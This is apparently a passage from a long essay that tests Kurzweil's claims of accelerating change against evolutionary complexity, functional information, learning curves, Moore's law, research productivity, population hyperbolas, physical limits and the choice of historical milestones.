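Here dB is a random change, σ is its size, μ is a constant upward push, θ is the favoured value, and α is the strength of the pull toward θ. In the best model, the favoured value shifts twice. The first shift is at the cynodonts, the group of synapsids from which mammals came, and the second is at a large group of mammals that includes primates, rodents, bats and hoofed animals.

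The random-walk and steady-trend models scored worst by a wide margin. The evidence for exactly two shifts is weaker, since a model with a single optimum did not score much worse on complexity. The measures also disagreed at the first shift, where the overall spread of vertebral shapes increased but neighbouring vertebrae became more alike.

After each shift, complexity approaches the new optimum and levels off, rather like one of Kurzweil's computing methods. The equation does not determine when the next shift will come. Jones and colleagues took the positions of the shifts from earlier work on synapsid backbones and suggest that the first shift accompanied a more active lifestyle that needed more oxygen.

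Li and colleagues reached a different result with a much larger sample of 1,136 living mammal species. They counted the vertebrae in each region of the backbone and used the family tree to estimate the counts for extinct ancestors. Their measures of complexity rise with the number of vertebrae and with how evenly these are divided between regions. They found strong evidence that increases in complexity outnumber decreases and that lineages with high complexity tend to become more complex still. The increases came in bursts, at different rates in different groups. Before this, the only comparable evidence for a driven trend came from crustaceans, whose limbs have become more specialised in many separate lineages.

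This is respectable evidence for a driven trend in complexity, but only in a narrow sense of the word. If an animal with 13 rib-bearing vertebrae and 6 lumbar vertebrae has descendants with 12 and 7, the descendants score higher on evenness, although they have no more vertebrae and perhaps no new abilities. Other parts of the body have become less complex. Jones and colleagues point out, for example, that the skull lost bones as mammals evolved.

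### Change without selection

In *Biology's First Law* (2010), McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argued that complexity tends to increase even without natural selection. Their zero-force evolutionary law holds that diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever there is variation and heredity, unless selection or constraints oppose the increase. They define complexity as the number of different types of parts, or the degree of difference between parts, whatever the parts do.

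For example, the pickets of a new fence are identical, but over the years one loses some paint, another warps and a third cracks. The fence becomes more complex in McShea and Brandon's sense, though less useful. Now suppose that two vertebrae start at the same length and that each independently gains or loses a millimetre at random every million years. After t million years, the expected square of the difference between them is 2t, so the typical difference is about 1.4 millimetres after one million years and 14 millimetres after a hundred million. It grows as the square root of time, like the mean in the model with the wall.

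The law does not require a wall, because the parts of every organism become more different from one another whatever its starting point. Researchers therefore disagree about how to classify it. Jones and colleagues group it with active trends, while *Mapping life's disparity* describes it as a passive expansion of the maximum. In either case, selection does not favor organisms for being more complex.

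One objection to the law is that no real lineage is free of selection and constraint. For example, selection acts against a vertebra that becomes too different from its neighbours, because it cripples the animal. McShea and Brandon can reply that no real object is free of forces either, yet physicists still use Newton's first law. But physicists can calculate the forces on a planet and subtract them, while biologists can rarely do this for selection. This makes the law hard to test, because a defender can credit it when complexity rises and say that selection held complexity back when it does not.

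One way to test the law is to study organisms under weakened selection. In 2013 Leonore Fleming and McShea compared normal fruit flies with laboratory mutants, which face few of the usual dangers. The mutants were more complex, especially in parts under weak constraint. This supports the law, although geneticists tend to keep mutants that look odd, which may exaggerate the result.

Another proposal, constructive neutral evolution, explains how useless complexity can become permanent. In 2012 Joseph Thornton and colleagues reconstructed ancient versions of a ring of proteins that helps cells pump protons across membranes. The ring contains two kinds of protein in animals and three in fungi. The extra kind arose when a gene was duplicated and each copy then lost the ability to fit one of its neighbours in the ring. Fungi now need both copies, although the single ancestral protein could do the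 work of both in living yeast. The ring became more complex without gaining a new ability, and the change is hard to reverse.

These mechanisms give little support to Kurzweil. A warped fence and a protein ring with an unnecessary part have become more complex without serving their purposes any better, so they don't have more order in his sense.

### Functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), the astrobiologist Michael Wong, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and seven co-authors make a proposal closer to Kurzweil's idea of order. They argue that the known laws of physics leave out a tendency shared by stars, minerals and organisms. All three consist of many components that can combine in a vast number of ways. Natural processes keep producing new combinations, and some last better than others. Under their proposed law, functional information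 increases wherever these conditions hold.

Functional information measures how rare it is for a configuration to perform a function well:

I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

where F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function at least to degree E. An RNA molecule five units long, for example, has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences. If only one of them binds a certain target strongly enough, F is 1/1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If 32 of them do, it is 5 bits. It depends on the function, so a sequence that scores 10 bits for binding one molecule may score zero for binding another.

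The biologist Jack Szostak introduced the measure, functional information, in 2003 and showed that chemists can apply it to real molecules. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex*, he made many RNA molecules, picked out those that bound a target, mutated them and repeated the process. The functional information of the best binders rose toward its theoretical maximum. In 2007 Hazen and Szostak found a similar rise in computer programs that evolved to carry out calculations, though the increase sometimes came in sudden jumps.

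Wong and colleagues identify three sources of selection. The first is static persistence, in which a configuration lasts because nothing easily turns it into something more stable. A diamond at the Earth's surface would be more stable as graphite, but the change needs more energy than is available there. The second is dynamic persistence, in which a process keeps itself going, as a fire does when it heats nearby wood until it ignites. The third is selection for novelty, which favours systems that keep producing new functions. Flight gave several groups of animals new ways to find food and escape predators.

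Wong and colleagues' clearest non-living example is minerals. About 20 kinds condensed around ageing stars, and mineralogists have now described more than 5,900 on Earth. This is a large increase in variety, but counting minerals does not measure functional information. Calculating that requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs the chosen function. Wong and colleagues say this is not currently feasible for most complex systems, and Hazen told Quanta Magazine that it is impossible even for a single cell. He compares the problem to the asteroid belt, where nobody can calculate the exact motions of the asteroids but engineers can still steer spacecraft through. The comparison makes his law look easier to test than it is, because engineers can check their approximations against the spacecraft's actual path.

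The physicist Sara Walker, who has a rival theory of complexity, doubts that any experiment could show whether the law is right. Wong and colleagues, however, propose one test on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, where sunlight breaks up methane in the atmosphere and releases hydrogen. They suggest that acetylene on the surface may form graphene, a sheet of carbon that could hold the hydrogen until it reacts to make methane again, which would help the cycle sustain itself. NASA's Dragonfly, a rotorcraft mission to Titan, could look for evidence of this chemistry. Graphene alone would be weak support, because it might form on a suitable surface whether or not it helped to replace the methane.

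### The critics

Root-Bernstein (2024), in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, objected on evolutionary grounds that complexity evolves like any other trait and that Wong and colleagues neglect how common simple organisms are. She also criticised the phrase "selection for" function, which can suggest an agent that chooses.

In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) deny that evolution involves any agent or goal, and say that information no more drives evolution than mass drives gravity. They accept that most of the universe is in a simple state and that bacteria are extraordinarily successful. But they think the functional information of Earth's living things as a whole has clearly increased over about four billion years. This answers the charge that they expect every species to become more complex, but "clearly" is too strong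 without a measurement.

The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch was harsher. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), he accuses the law's proponents of ignoring a century of evolutionary theory and of supposing that natural selection relentlessly pursues complexity. The blog Why Evolution Is True quotes his examples in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025). Cells with a nucleus have more elaborate machinery for making proteins than bacteria do, but they are no faster or more accurate at it, and they grow more slowly. Parasites often lose genes. The blog adds the example of tapeworms, which have lost their digestive system and many of their senses.

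Lynch thinks that cellular complexity grows mainly where selection is weak. In a small population, chance can spread a slightly harmful mutation, such as one that adds a needless component. The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how often this happens. Compared with a mutation that has no effect, the chance that a new mutation eventually spreads to the whole population is

4Ns/(1 − e^(−4Ns))

where N is the effective size of the population and s is the mutation's effect on reproduction. Suppose that an extra component reduces reproduction by one part in 100,000, so s is −0.00001. In a population of 10,000 the mutation is still about 81 per cent as likely to spread as a harmless one. In a population of ten million it has practically no chance. Large animals have much smaller populations than bacteria, so they accumulate more of this clutter.

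If Lynch is right, our cells are complex partly because selection failed, which fits poorly with a law that explains complexity by selection. The blog's author agrees with most of Lynch's argument and objects only to his remark that few lineages have become more complex, since most multicellular organisms have.

Lynch also complains that the law lacks useful definitions of function and information. The complaint is fair about function, which the formula leaves open, but not about information, which it defines exactly. Wong and colleagues had already allowed in 2023 that an organism can lose some functions while its functional information for the selected function rises. For example, a tapeworm without a gut may be a better parasite. Lynch's examples therefore don't refute the law, but if losing a gut and gaining one can both count as increases, observers need to specify the function in advance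 for either to count as evidence.

Hazen and Wong maintain their position in *Time's Second Arrow*, their 2026 book for general readers, which presents the growth of order as an arrow of time beside the one that the second law of thermodynamics provides. Wong gave the main reasons to Quanta Magazine. He thinks that biology is only one example of a more general kind of evolution, and that information may be as basic to the universe as mass, charge and energy. The first claim is plausible, since minerals and organisms are both selected for survival. The second requires a quantity that physicists can measure as they measure mass, without first choosing a function.

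### What a rock's function is

Biologists readily say that a heart has a function, but a rock seems to have none. Hazen says that for a rock, "function" means only that some selective process favours one configuration over many others. A diamond would last just as long if no one ever had a use for it, so its persistence has ordinary causes and is, in Mayr's terms, teleomatic.

Selection for novelty doesn't require a purpose, though it sounds more purposive because an invention may prove useful only much later. A lineage that varies a great deal can prosper because variation helped its ancestors. Feathers may first have kept animals warm, and only later helped some of them to fly. Wong and colleagues don't propose a law of Nagel's kind, under which feathers would have spread in the early animals *because* flight would one day be possible.

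The law does not specify which functions the environment will select, so it does not support a claim of general progress. Some readers still see a purpose in it. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, for example, takes the law to show that life "progresses toward states of greater integration".

Defining function as whatever helps a thing last risks reducing the law to the claim that lasting things last. *Why Does Life Exist?* (2026) shows that a version of the law needs few assumptions. In its model, a system faces possible future demands and dies if it cannot meet one that arrives. If every combination of demands is equally likely, a system that can meet b of the u possible demands survives with probability 2^(b − u).

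In a hypothetical population facing ten possible demands, half the systems can meet eight of them and half can meet nine. Those that can meet eight survive one time in four, and those that can meet nine survive one time in two, so the more flexible kind makes up two-thirds of the survivors. The more flexible kind scores one bit because half of the original population is that flexible, and the less flexible kind scores zero. The average therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.67 bits. This happens because survival depends on flexibility, and the more flexible systems need not be more complex.

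Wong and colleagues propose a stronger version, which holds that the conditions for selection exist far outside biology. But they point out that selection alone can't keep functional information rising. Either the range of possible configurations has to expand or the standard of performance has to go up. With RNA five units long, selection can't raise functional information above 10 bits. Longer molecules raise the limit, but the law does not predict when they will appear.

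### Direction without a rate

Wong and colleagues write that innovation seems to speed up in both biology and technology. They suggest this happens because organisms that process information better can tap new sources of energy, which then support new ways of learning. This feedback resembles Kurzweil's, and its strength is just as uncertain. Wong and colleagues leave it to future experiments to measure how evolution speeds up with more components, more configurations or stronger selection. Their examples also include systems that stop evolving, such as a frozen planet whose minerals hardly change any more.

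Even the shape of the curve depends on the unit. If a chemist keeps the better half of the remaining RNA sequences in each round, functional information grows linearly, by one bit per round, while the odds against finding an equally good sequence by chance grow exponentially, doubling each round. If the chemist keeps only the best quarter, functional information rises by two bits per round and the odds quadruple. Wong and colleagues' law is compatible with all of these results until the sequences run out.

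*Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, an earlier paper from 2006, proposed a rate by fitting an exponential curve to the size of the functional part of the genome in a handful of groups, from bacteria to mammals. On this curve, the size doubles roughly every 350 million years. Extended backwards, the curve puts the origin of life about ten billion years ago, before the Earth existed. A reviewer thought that the method took the assumption of a constant rate to an extreme, and the author replied that there was no evidence of considerable fluctuation. If the author is right, genomes have grown by a constant percentage for billions of years, without the acceleration that Kurzweil describes. Chip capacity that doubles every two years grows about 175 million times as fast as the fitted genome size.

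## Why technology improves at steady rates, and when it stops

The mechanisms biologists have proposed could give evolution a direction, but none of them sets a rate. Many technologies, by contrast, have improved by a nearly constant percentage a year for decades. Economists and sociologists explain these steady rates by what buyers, companies and researchers do, and their explanations also suggest what would stop the improvement.

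### Learning and demand

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. As a formula, Wright's law is

c = c₀·(z/z₀)^(−α)

where c is the unit cost, z is cumulative production, and c₀ and z₀ are their starting values. Each doubling saves a fraction 1 − 2^(−α) of the cost, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate. If the learning rate is 20 per cent, α is about 0.32.

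The date doesn't appear in this formula, so Wright's law produces a trend over time only if production follows one. Devendra Sahal pointed out the connection in 1979, as Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) explain in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* If cumulative production grows exponentially, by a fraction r each year, then after t years

c = c₀·(1 + r)^(−αt)

and the cost falls exponentially too. With a learning rate of 20 per cent and production growing 40 per cent a year, the cost falls by about 10 per cent a year and halves in a little over six years. If production grows only 10 per cent a year, the cost falls by about 3 per cent a year and takes almost 23 years to halve. The manufacturer learns just as much from each doubling in both cases, but has to wait seven years for a doubling instead of two.

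If annual output stops growing, the savings slow down. A factory that makes 1,000 units every year doubles its total by the end of the second year, and again by the end of the fourth, eighth and sixteenth.

A steady fall in cost therefore depends on steadily growing demand. Lafond and colleagues found that cumulative production does follow a fairly smooth exponential for most of the 51 products and technologies in their data. Part of the reason may be the falling cost itself, since people buy more of what gets cheaper. Suppose that annual sales are proportional to c^(−ε), where ε measures how strongly buyers respond to the price. Then

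dz/dt = k·z^(αε)

where k is a constant, and production grows exponentially only if αε equals 1. With α at 0.32, ε must be about 3.1, so that a price cut of 1 per cent raises annual sales by about 3.1 per cent. Few products attract new buyers that readily. If ε is lower, cheaper products alone can't keep production growing exponentially, and it needs help from rising incomes or new uses. Chips have found one new use after another, from calculators to phones to data centres.

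Experience may also be only part of the cause, since bigger factories and cheaper materials lower costs too. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2000 study arguing that past production matters because it leads companies to expect higher sales, which makes research worth paying for. They also cite work on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a rival rule called Goddard's law ties cost to annual production. If a factory makes 1,000 units every year, its costs should keep falling ever more slowly under Wright's law but stay constant under Goddard's.

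Some things hardly get cheaper. *Wright meets Markowitz* puts α near zero for most minerals and fossil fuels, whereas the Model T Ford followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). This matters even for products that do get cheaper, because they contain raw materials. If a $100 device contains $10 of metals whose price never changes, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the rest of its cost by 20 per cent, the device will cost just under $20 after ten doublings. The next doubling will save only about 10 per cent, and with further doublings the cost will approach the $10 spent on metals.

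### Moore's law as a shared target

In the chip industry, the forecast known as Moore's law became one of the causes of the trend. Each new generation of chips needs new printing machines, purer chemicals and new design software, which come from different companies. A supplier that is ready two years before the others has nobody to sell to, and it loses its customers if it is two years late. The companies all do best if they agree on a date, and they used Moore's law to set it.

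From the early 1990s, the US Semiconductor Industry Association published roadmaps that set a timetable for the trend. Its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined at the end of the decade. The roadmaps specified, up to fifteen years ahead, how small the parts of each chip generation should be and what the tools would have to do. They marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Companies then knew where to spend their research money. The last edition came out in 2016.

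The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in his 1996 book *Knowing Machines*, explained steady technological trends as self-fulfilling prophecies. The classic example is a rumour that a bank will fail, which makes customers withdraw their money until it does. In MacKenzie's account, a trend lasts partly because engineers and managers believe it will. They assume their competitors will keep up the usual pace, so they invest enough to match it, and their competitors do the same.

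In this account, human goals drive improvement, but belief was not enough to meet every target. The 2001 roadmap projected clock speeds of more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but most of the fast processors on sale that year ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. The same companies, with the same incentives, came much closer to their targets for transistor counts. A shared target can direct money and synchronise suppliers, but it could not stop smaller transistors from leaking current.

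Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, said in his 1999 lecture *What Next?* that the computer industry had kept up its doubling for a century by inventing its way around each barrier, and that "if we stop innovating it will stop tomorrow". Gray also showed that several efforts can combine into one smooth curve. He estimated that hardware was improving by 60 per cent a year and software by 40 per cent. Together, these gains multiply performance by 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24 each year, more than doubling it, although neither would do so alone.

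Fisher and Severini find a similar effect of belief in artificial intelligence. People who are sure that AI will transform society feel pressure to develop it first, and their investment makes the forecast more likely to come true. Such belief may speed up a feasible technology, but it is not evidence that the technology is feasible.

### More researchers for each doubling

Roadmaps and growing sales pay for research, but they don't determine how much new knowledge the research produces. Growth economists describe that with an idea-production equation:

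dA/dt = δ·R·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, but lower and possibly negative if people have already found the easy ideas.

With constant research effort, φ works like the exponent in Kurzweil's feedback equation. Real research effort has grown, though, which changes the outcome.

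| Exponent φ | Constant research effort | Research effort growing at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Growth rate fades toward zero | Exponential growth in the long run |
| Exactly 1 | Exponential growth | Growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Above 1 | Infinity at a finite date | Infinity at an earlier date |

In the upper right-hand case, technology grows at a steady percentage rate only if research effort keeps growing. The growth rate is δ·R/A^(1−φ), which stays constant only if research effort, R, rises as fast as A^(1−φ). So if R grows at rate n, technology settles at a growth rate of n/(1 − φ). When φ is ½ and the number of researchers grows 4 per cent a year, technology grows 8 per cent a year. If companies stop adding researchers, technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

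In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) gives a reason to doubt that φ is above 1. Better technology would then keep raising its own growth rate, by larger and larger amounts. Growth in income per head rose from about 0.5 to 2 per cent a year over the nineteenth century, but it certainly did not exceed 3.5 per cent over the twentieth. If φ were 4, a single doubling of technology, such as the one that followed the Second World War, would have made it grow eight times as fast.

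In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research steady growth requires. They divided chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year, while the effective number of researchers grew by nearly 7 per cent a year. Each doubling in transistors took eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. This is the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad uses against Kurzweil.

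From these two rates, φ is roughly 0.8, if n/(1 − φ) is 35 per cent and n is 7 per cent. That is close to 1, the value at which a fixed number of researchers could have sustained Moore's law. But with φ at 0.8 and research effort fixed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors would have grown about a thousandfold over 43 years instead of about three-millionfold, and its growth rate would have fallen below 9 per cent a year.

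Bloom and his colleagues also found declining research productivity in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole. Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund later found the same decline among companies in Germany and China. Other economists dispute that this means ideas are getting harder to find. Teresa Fort and colleagues, in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), found no comparable fall in the number of patents that American companies get from their research. The link between patents and growth was also fairly stable, and the long decline was in growth unrelated to patenting. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, so these results don't settle whether good ideas are getting harder to find.

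Part of the eighteen-fold rise in chip research effort may reflect rival companies duplicating one another's work. Some of the research also lowered power consumption and produced new kinds of chip, which a count of transistors leaves out. Correcting for these factors could shrink the estimate considerably, but they would have to explain nearly all of the rise to show that sustaining Moore's law had not come to require more research.

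Measured progress also depends on the choice of scale. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Moore's law is a claim about doublings, and by that measure a chip researcher in 2014 achieved one-eighteenth as much as one in 1971. But the 2014 researcher added more than 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip.

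Research effort can't grow by 7 per cent a year indefinitely in a world economy that grows by about 3 per cent. If its growth slowed to 3 per cent a year and φ stayed at 0.8, the number of transistors would eventually grow by 15 per cent a year, doubling every four to five years. The trend would slow because society couldn't keep adding people and money to research at the earlier rate, even if no method had reached its physical limit.

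### The population that was going to be infinite

Human population shows what happens when research effort depends on technology. For most of history, better farming fed more people, who came up with more ideas about farming. This feedback explains why von Foerster's hyperbola fitted two thousand years of population estimates, and also why it stopped fitting long before 13 November 2026, the date when the curve reaches infinity.

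Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions until humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature. The growth rate might therefore rise with the population, and a least-squares fit to 24 estimates gave

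N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond the last observation. This is true of the calendar, as 69 years is a small addition to two millennia, but in those years the population had to grow from three billion to infinity. The curve also failed in the other direction. It put a lone first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as they cheerfully reported.

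Even weak feedback is enough for a singularity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from an equation with an ordinary exponential part and a small feedback part:

dy/dt = (y + K·y²)/τ

where y is the population, τ is a time constant and K is the strength of the feedback. Starting from y₀, the population reaches infinity after τ·ln(1 + 1/(K·y₀)) years. If τ is 50 years and the feedback at first adds 1 per cent to the growth rate, infinity is 231 years away. If the feedback adds only 0.1 per cent, infinity is 345 years away. Making the feedback ten times weaker postpones the date by little more than a century, provided that nothing else changes in the meantime.

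#### Kremer's explanation

The coalition idea does not clearly explain why the growth rate should be proportional to population rather than, say, to its square root. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), von Foerster never explained this convincingly, while Kremer's model produces the same curve from an economic argument.

Kremer starts with farmers on a fixed amount of land. Their total output is A·p^β, where A is the level of technology, p is population and β is less than 1, so each additional farmer adds less than the one before. Like Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that the population grows until income per head falls to the level at which births just replace deaths. Better technology therefore eventually increases the population without raising income per head. If β is two-thirds, technology that is 1 per cent better eventually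 supports about 3 per cent more people.

Kremer then assumes that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something. An invention costs the same however many people use it, so twice as many people improve everyone's technology twice as fast:

(dA/dt)/A = g·p

where g is research productivity per person. Combining this with the Malthusian assumption gives

(dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1 − β)

The growth rate of the population is proportional to its size, which is the condition for a hyperbola.

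Kremer tested this on population estimates that begin a million years ago with *Homo erectus*. He found that the annual growth rate, in per cent, was about 0.52 times the population in billions. If that relation had held from 1960, when there were 3.02 billion people, the population would have become infinite around 2023. The fit averages over many setbacks. World population was 190 million in both AD 200 and AD 400, and the Black Death reduced it.

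Population estimates for the distant past are also partly guesswork, and historians who expected steady acceleration could have unintentionally built it into their figures. Kremer thinks the main compilers, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, instead believed that population jumps after a major invention and then levels off.

Other evidence supports Kremer's model. Ashraf and Galor (2011) found that, before 1500, better technology and more productive land had no significant effect on income per head, as Malthus would have expected. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the connected continents of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. This is suggestive, but there are only a few such regions, and the largest also had more plants and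 animals that people could domesticate.

#### How the feedback ended

The formula stayed close to the real population for more than thirty years after 1960. In the table, the real figures up to 1990 come from Kremer and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
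| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

In 1987, the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was indeed ahead of the formula, but the feedback had already broken down. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). In the 1980s the population grew by 1.8 per cent a year, while the formula required 2.4 per cent. The total was still ahead because the population had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s, but that lead was shrinking.

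This probably explains why people date the failure differently. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, while the historian MacEachern puts it around 1993, roughly when the real total fell below the curve. Anyone who watches only the total can notice the end of a trend a couple of decades late.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought that stopping population growth would take a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate by about half and bring families down to just over two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster wanted people to act and to see how hopeless it is to extrapolate from an unchanging model.

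Births then fell by about as much as the paper had proposed, though nobody set up a worldwide control. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). Some governments, above all China's, pushed hard to lower births, but fertility also fell where the state did little. The United Nations projects that global fertility will drop below replacement level around 2050, but an analysis reported in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) finds that it probably already has.

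Kremer's full model explains why the feedback between population and technology ended once technology improved fast enough. Families can have only so many children, which limits population growth, but in the simple model technology can improve faster and faster. Eventually technology grows faster than the population, and income per head rises. As parents get richer, they at first have more surviving children, then fewer, as their time becomes more valuable and education matters more. Population growth then slows without famine or environmental collapse. It had already slowed when Kremer wrote in 1993, so he was explaining the slowdown rather than forecasting it.

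The hyperbola had a real cause, but extending it in 1960 was still a mistake. It held only while better technology led to more children, and no one could tell from two thousand years of population totals how long that would last. Looking for the conditions behind the trend, as Popper advised, would have been more useful than fitting the curve more closely.

Research kept growing after population growth slowed because companies and governments employed a larger share of people as researchers. That share can't rise forever, and the population should peak this century. Computers that do research could restore the feedback between technology and the number of researchers, since better technology would then produce more researchers without the wait for children to grow up. Whether growth would become exponential or hyperbolic would depend on φ and on how fast people could build and power the computers.

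### What physics allows

Physical laws limit some of these curves. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least k·T·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and no improvement in manufacturing can reduce it.

Exponential growth reaches even a distant limit soon. Walsh cites Koomey's law, the observation that the number of computations per joule has doubled about every 19 months since the 1950s. If computers use a million times Landauer's minimum energy for each bit they erase, they would reach the limit after 20 more doublings, or about 32 years at that pace. If they use a billion times the minimum, the limit is about 47 years away. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the starting point therefore changes the date by only about 16 years.

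But Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to computing as such. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle work without erasing anything, by keeping every step reversible. Nobody has built a reversible computer that competes with ordinary ones, but the limit does not rule one out. It also does not restrict how many computers people build or how cheaply they build them.

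The size of atoms sets a similar limit on shrinking. Neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so a part ten nanometres wide is about forty atoms across. Halving that width five more times would bring it close to a single atom. Each halving fits four times as many parts into the same area, so the number of parts on a flat chip could double about ten more times at most. Engineers can stack parts in layers, as Kurzweil expects, though every layer adds heat and cost.

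Physical limits are therefore a strong argument against endless doubling of any fixed measure, such as transistors per square millimetre, but a weak one against another decade or two of progress. Progress may also level off before it reaches those limits. Walsh gives the example of a machine that improves itself for ever, but by half as much each time. If the first improvement adds 50 per cent of its original ability, the machine never becomes more than twice as good as it was, even if the laws of physics would allow much more.

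Faster computers may also let people do disappointingly little more. For some problems, every known method of finding an exact solution takes twice as many steps for each item added. A computer a thousand times faster can then handle only ten more items in the same time, and forty years of speed doubling every two years adds only twenty. Programmers often get around this by accepting a good solution instead of the best one.

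## How the choice of milestones can create acceleration

Kurzweil's longest curve, which runs from the origin of life to the personal computer, is based on milestones rather than things anyone with good records can count, such as transistors or people. This 2005 chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots the time to the next event against each event's age, both on logarithmic scales, where each step is a factor of ten. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the next milestone, more complex cells, while fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as proof of continual acceleration.

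Kurzweil's list of milestones includes both the Cambrian explosion and the personal computer. He expected the objection that the line on his chart depends on which events he selected, and wrote that it does not. He supports this with a second chart that combines fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. A third chart shows 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had extracted from thirteen of these lists.

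Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, pooled 302 dates and grouped them into clusters. He could not measure how much complexity each milestone added, so he assumed that all milestones were equally important. He defined importance as the complexity that an event adds, multiplied by the time until the next event. The complexity added is then

ΔC = I/ΔT

where I is the importance that all milestones share and ΔT is the gap to the next one. If the gap halves, the complexity doubles by definition. Modis's complexity curve is therefore the list of gaps turned upside down, and it is only as good as the list.

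### A straight line from any history

Suppose that a writer keeps about two events for every tenfold span of time before the present, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each event is then √10, or about 3.16, times as old as the next. If an event happened a years ago, the gap to the next one is

a − a/√10 ≈ 0.68a

Every gap is 68 per cent of the event's age, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. With k events per tenfold span, the gap for an event of age a is a·(1 − 10^(−1/k)). Changing k moves the line up or down, but it stays straight.

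The line appears regardless of the true rate of change. If one important event had happened every year for a million years, a writer might keep two of the 90 events between 10 and 100 years ago, and two of the 900,000 between 100,000 and a million years ago. The chart would then show strong acceleration, even though events happened at a constant rate.

Writers have ordinary reasons to choose milestones in roughly this way. They know more about recent events, and less evidence survives from older ones. They also tend to see a series of old events as a single event. For example, the invention of agriculture took many generations in several parts of the world, but it now looks like one milestone.

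The same rule makes change look fastest at the time of writing, whenever that is. In the table, one writer lists milestones in 1900 and another in 2000.

| Years before writing | Date on the 1900 list | Date on the 2000 list | Years to next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 1000 | 684 |
| 316 | 1584 | 1684 | 216 |
| 100 | 1800 | 1900 | 68 |
| 32 | 1868 | 1968 | 22 |
| 10 | 1890 | 1990 | 7 |

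Both writers conclude that history has never moved so fast, but the earlier one finds three milestones between 1800 and 1890, while the later one finds none between 1684 and 1900. Real lists also compress the past. Modis's 2002 list combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane into a single milestone a hundred years earlier. Someone writing in 1900 would probably have given electricity its own entry, and perhaps the telegraph and the telephone too.

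### What Kurzweil's critics noticed

Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), complained that the chart "cheats" because it stops about thirty years before the book appeared. He extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart. Drum did agree with Kurzweil that faster hardware would lead to intelligent machines.

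In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued more generally that the same chart drawn in 1800 would have shown the Singularity arriving in 1800. The events on Modis's list that had happened by then do form a roughly straight line if their ages are counted from that year.

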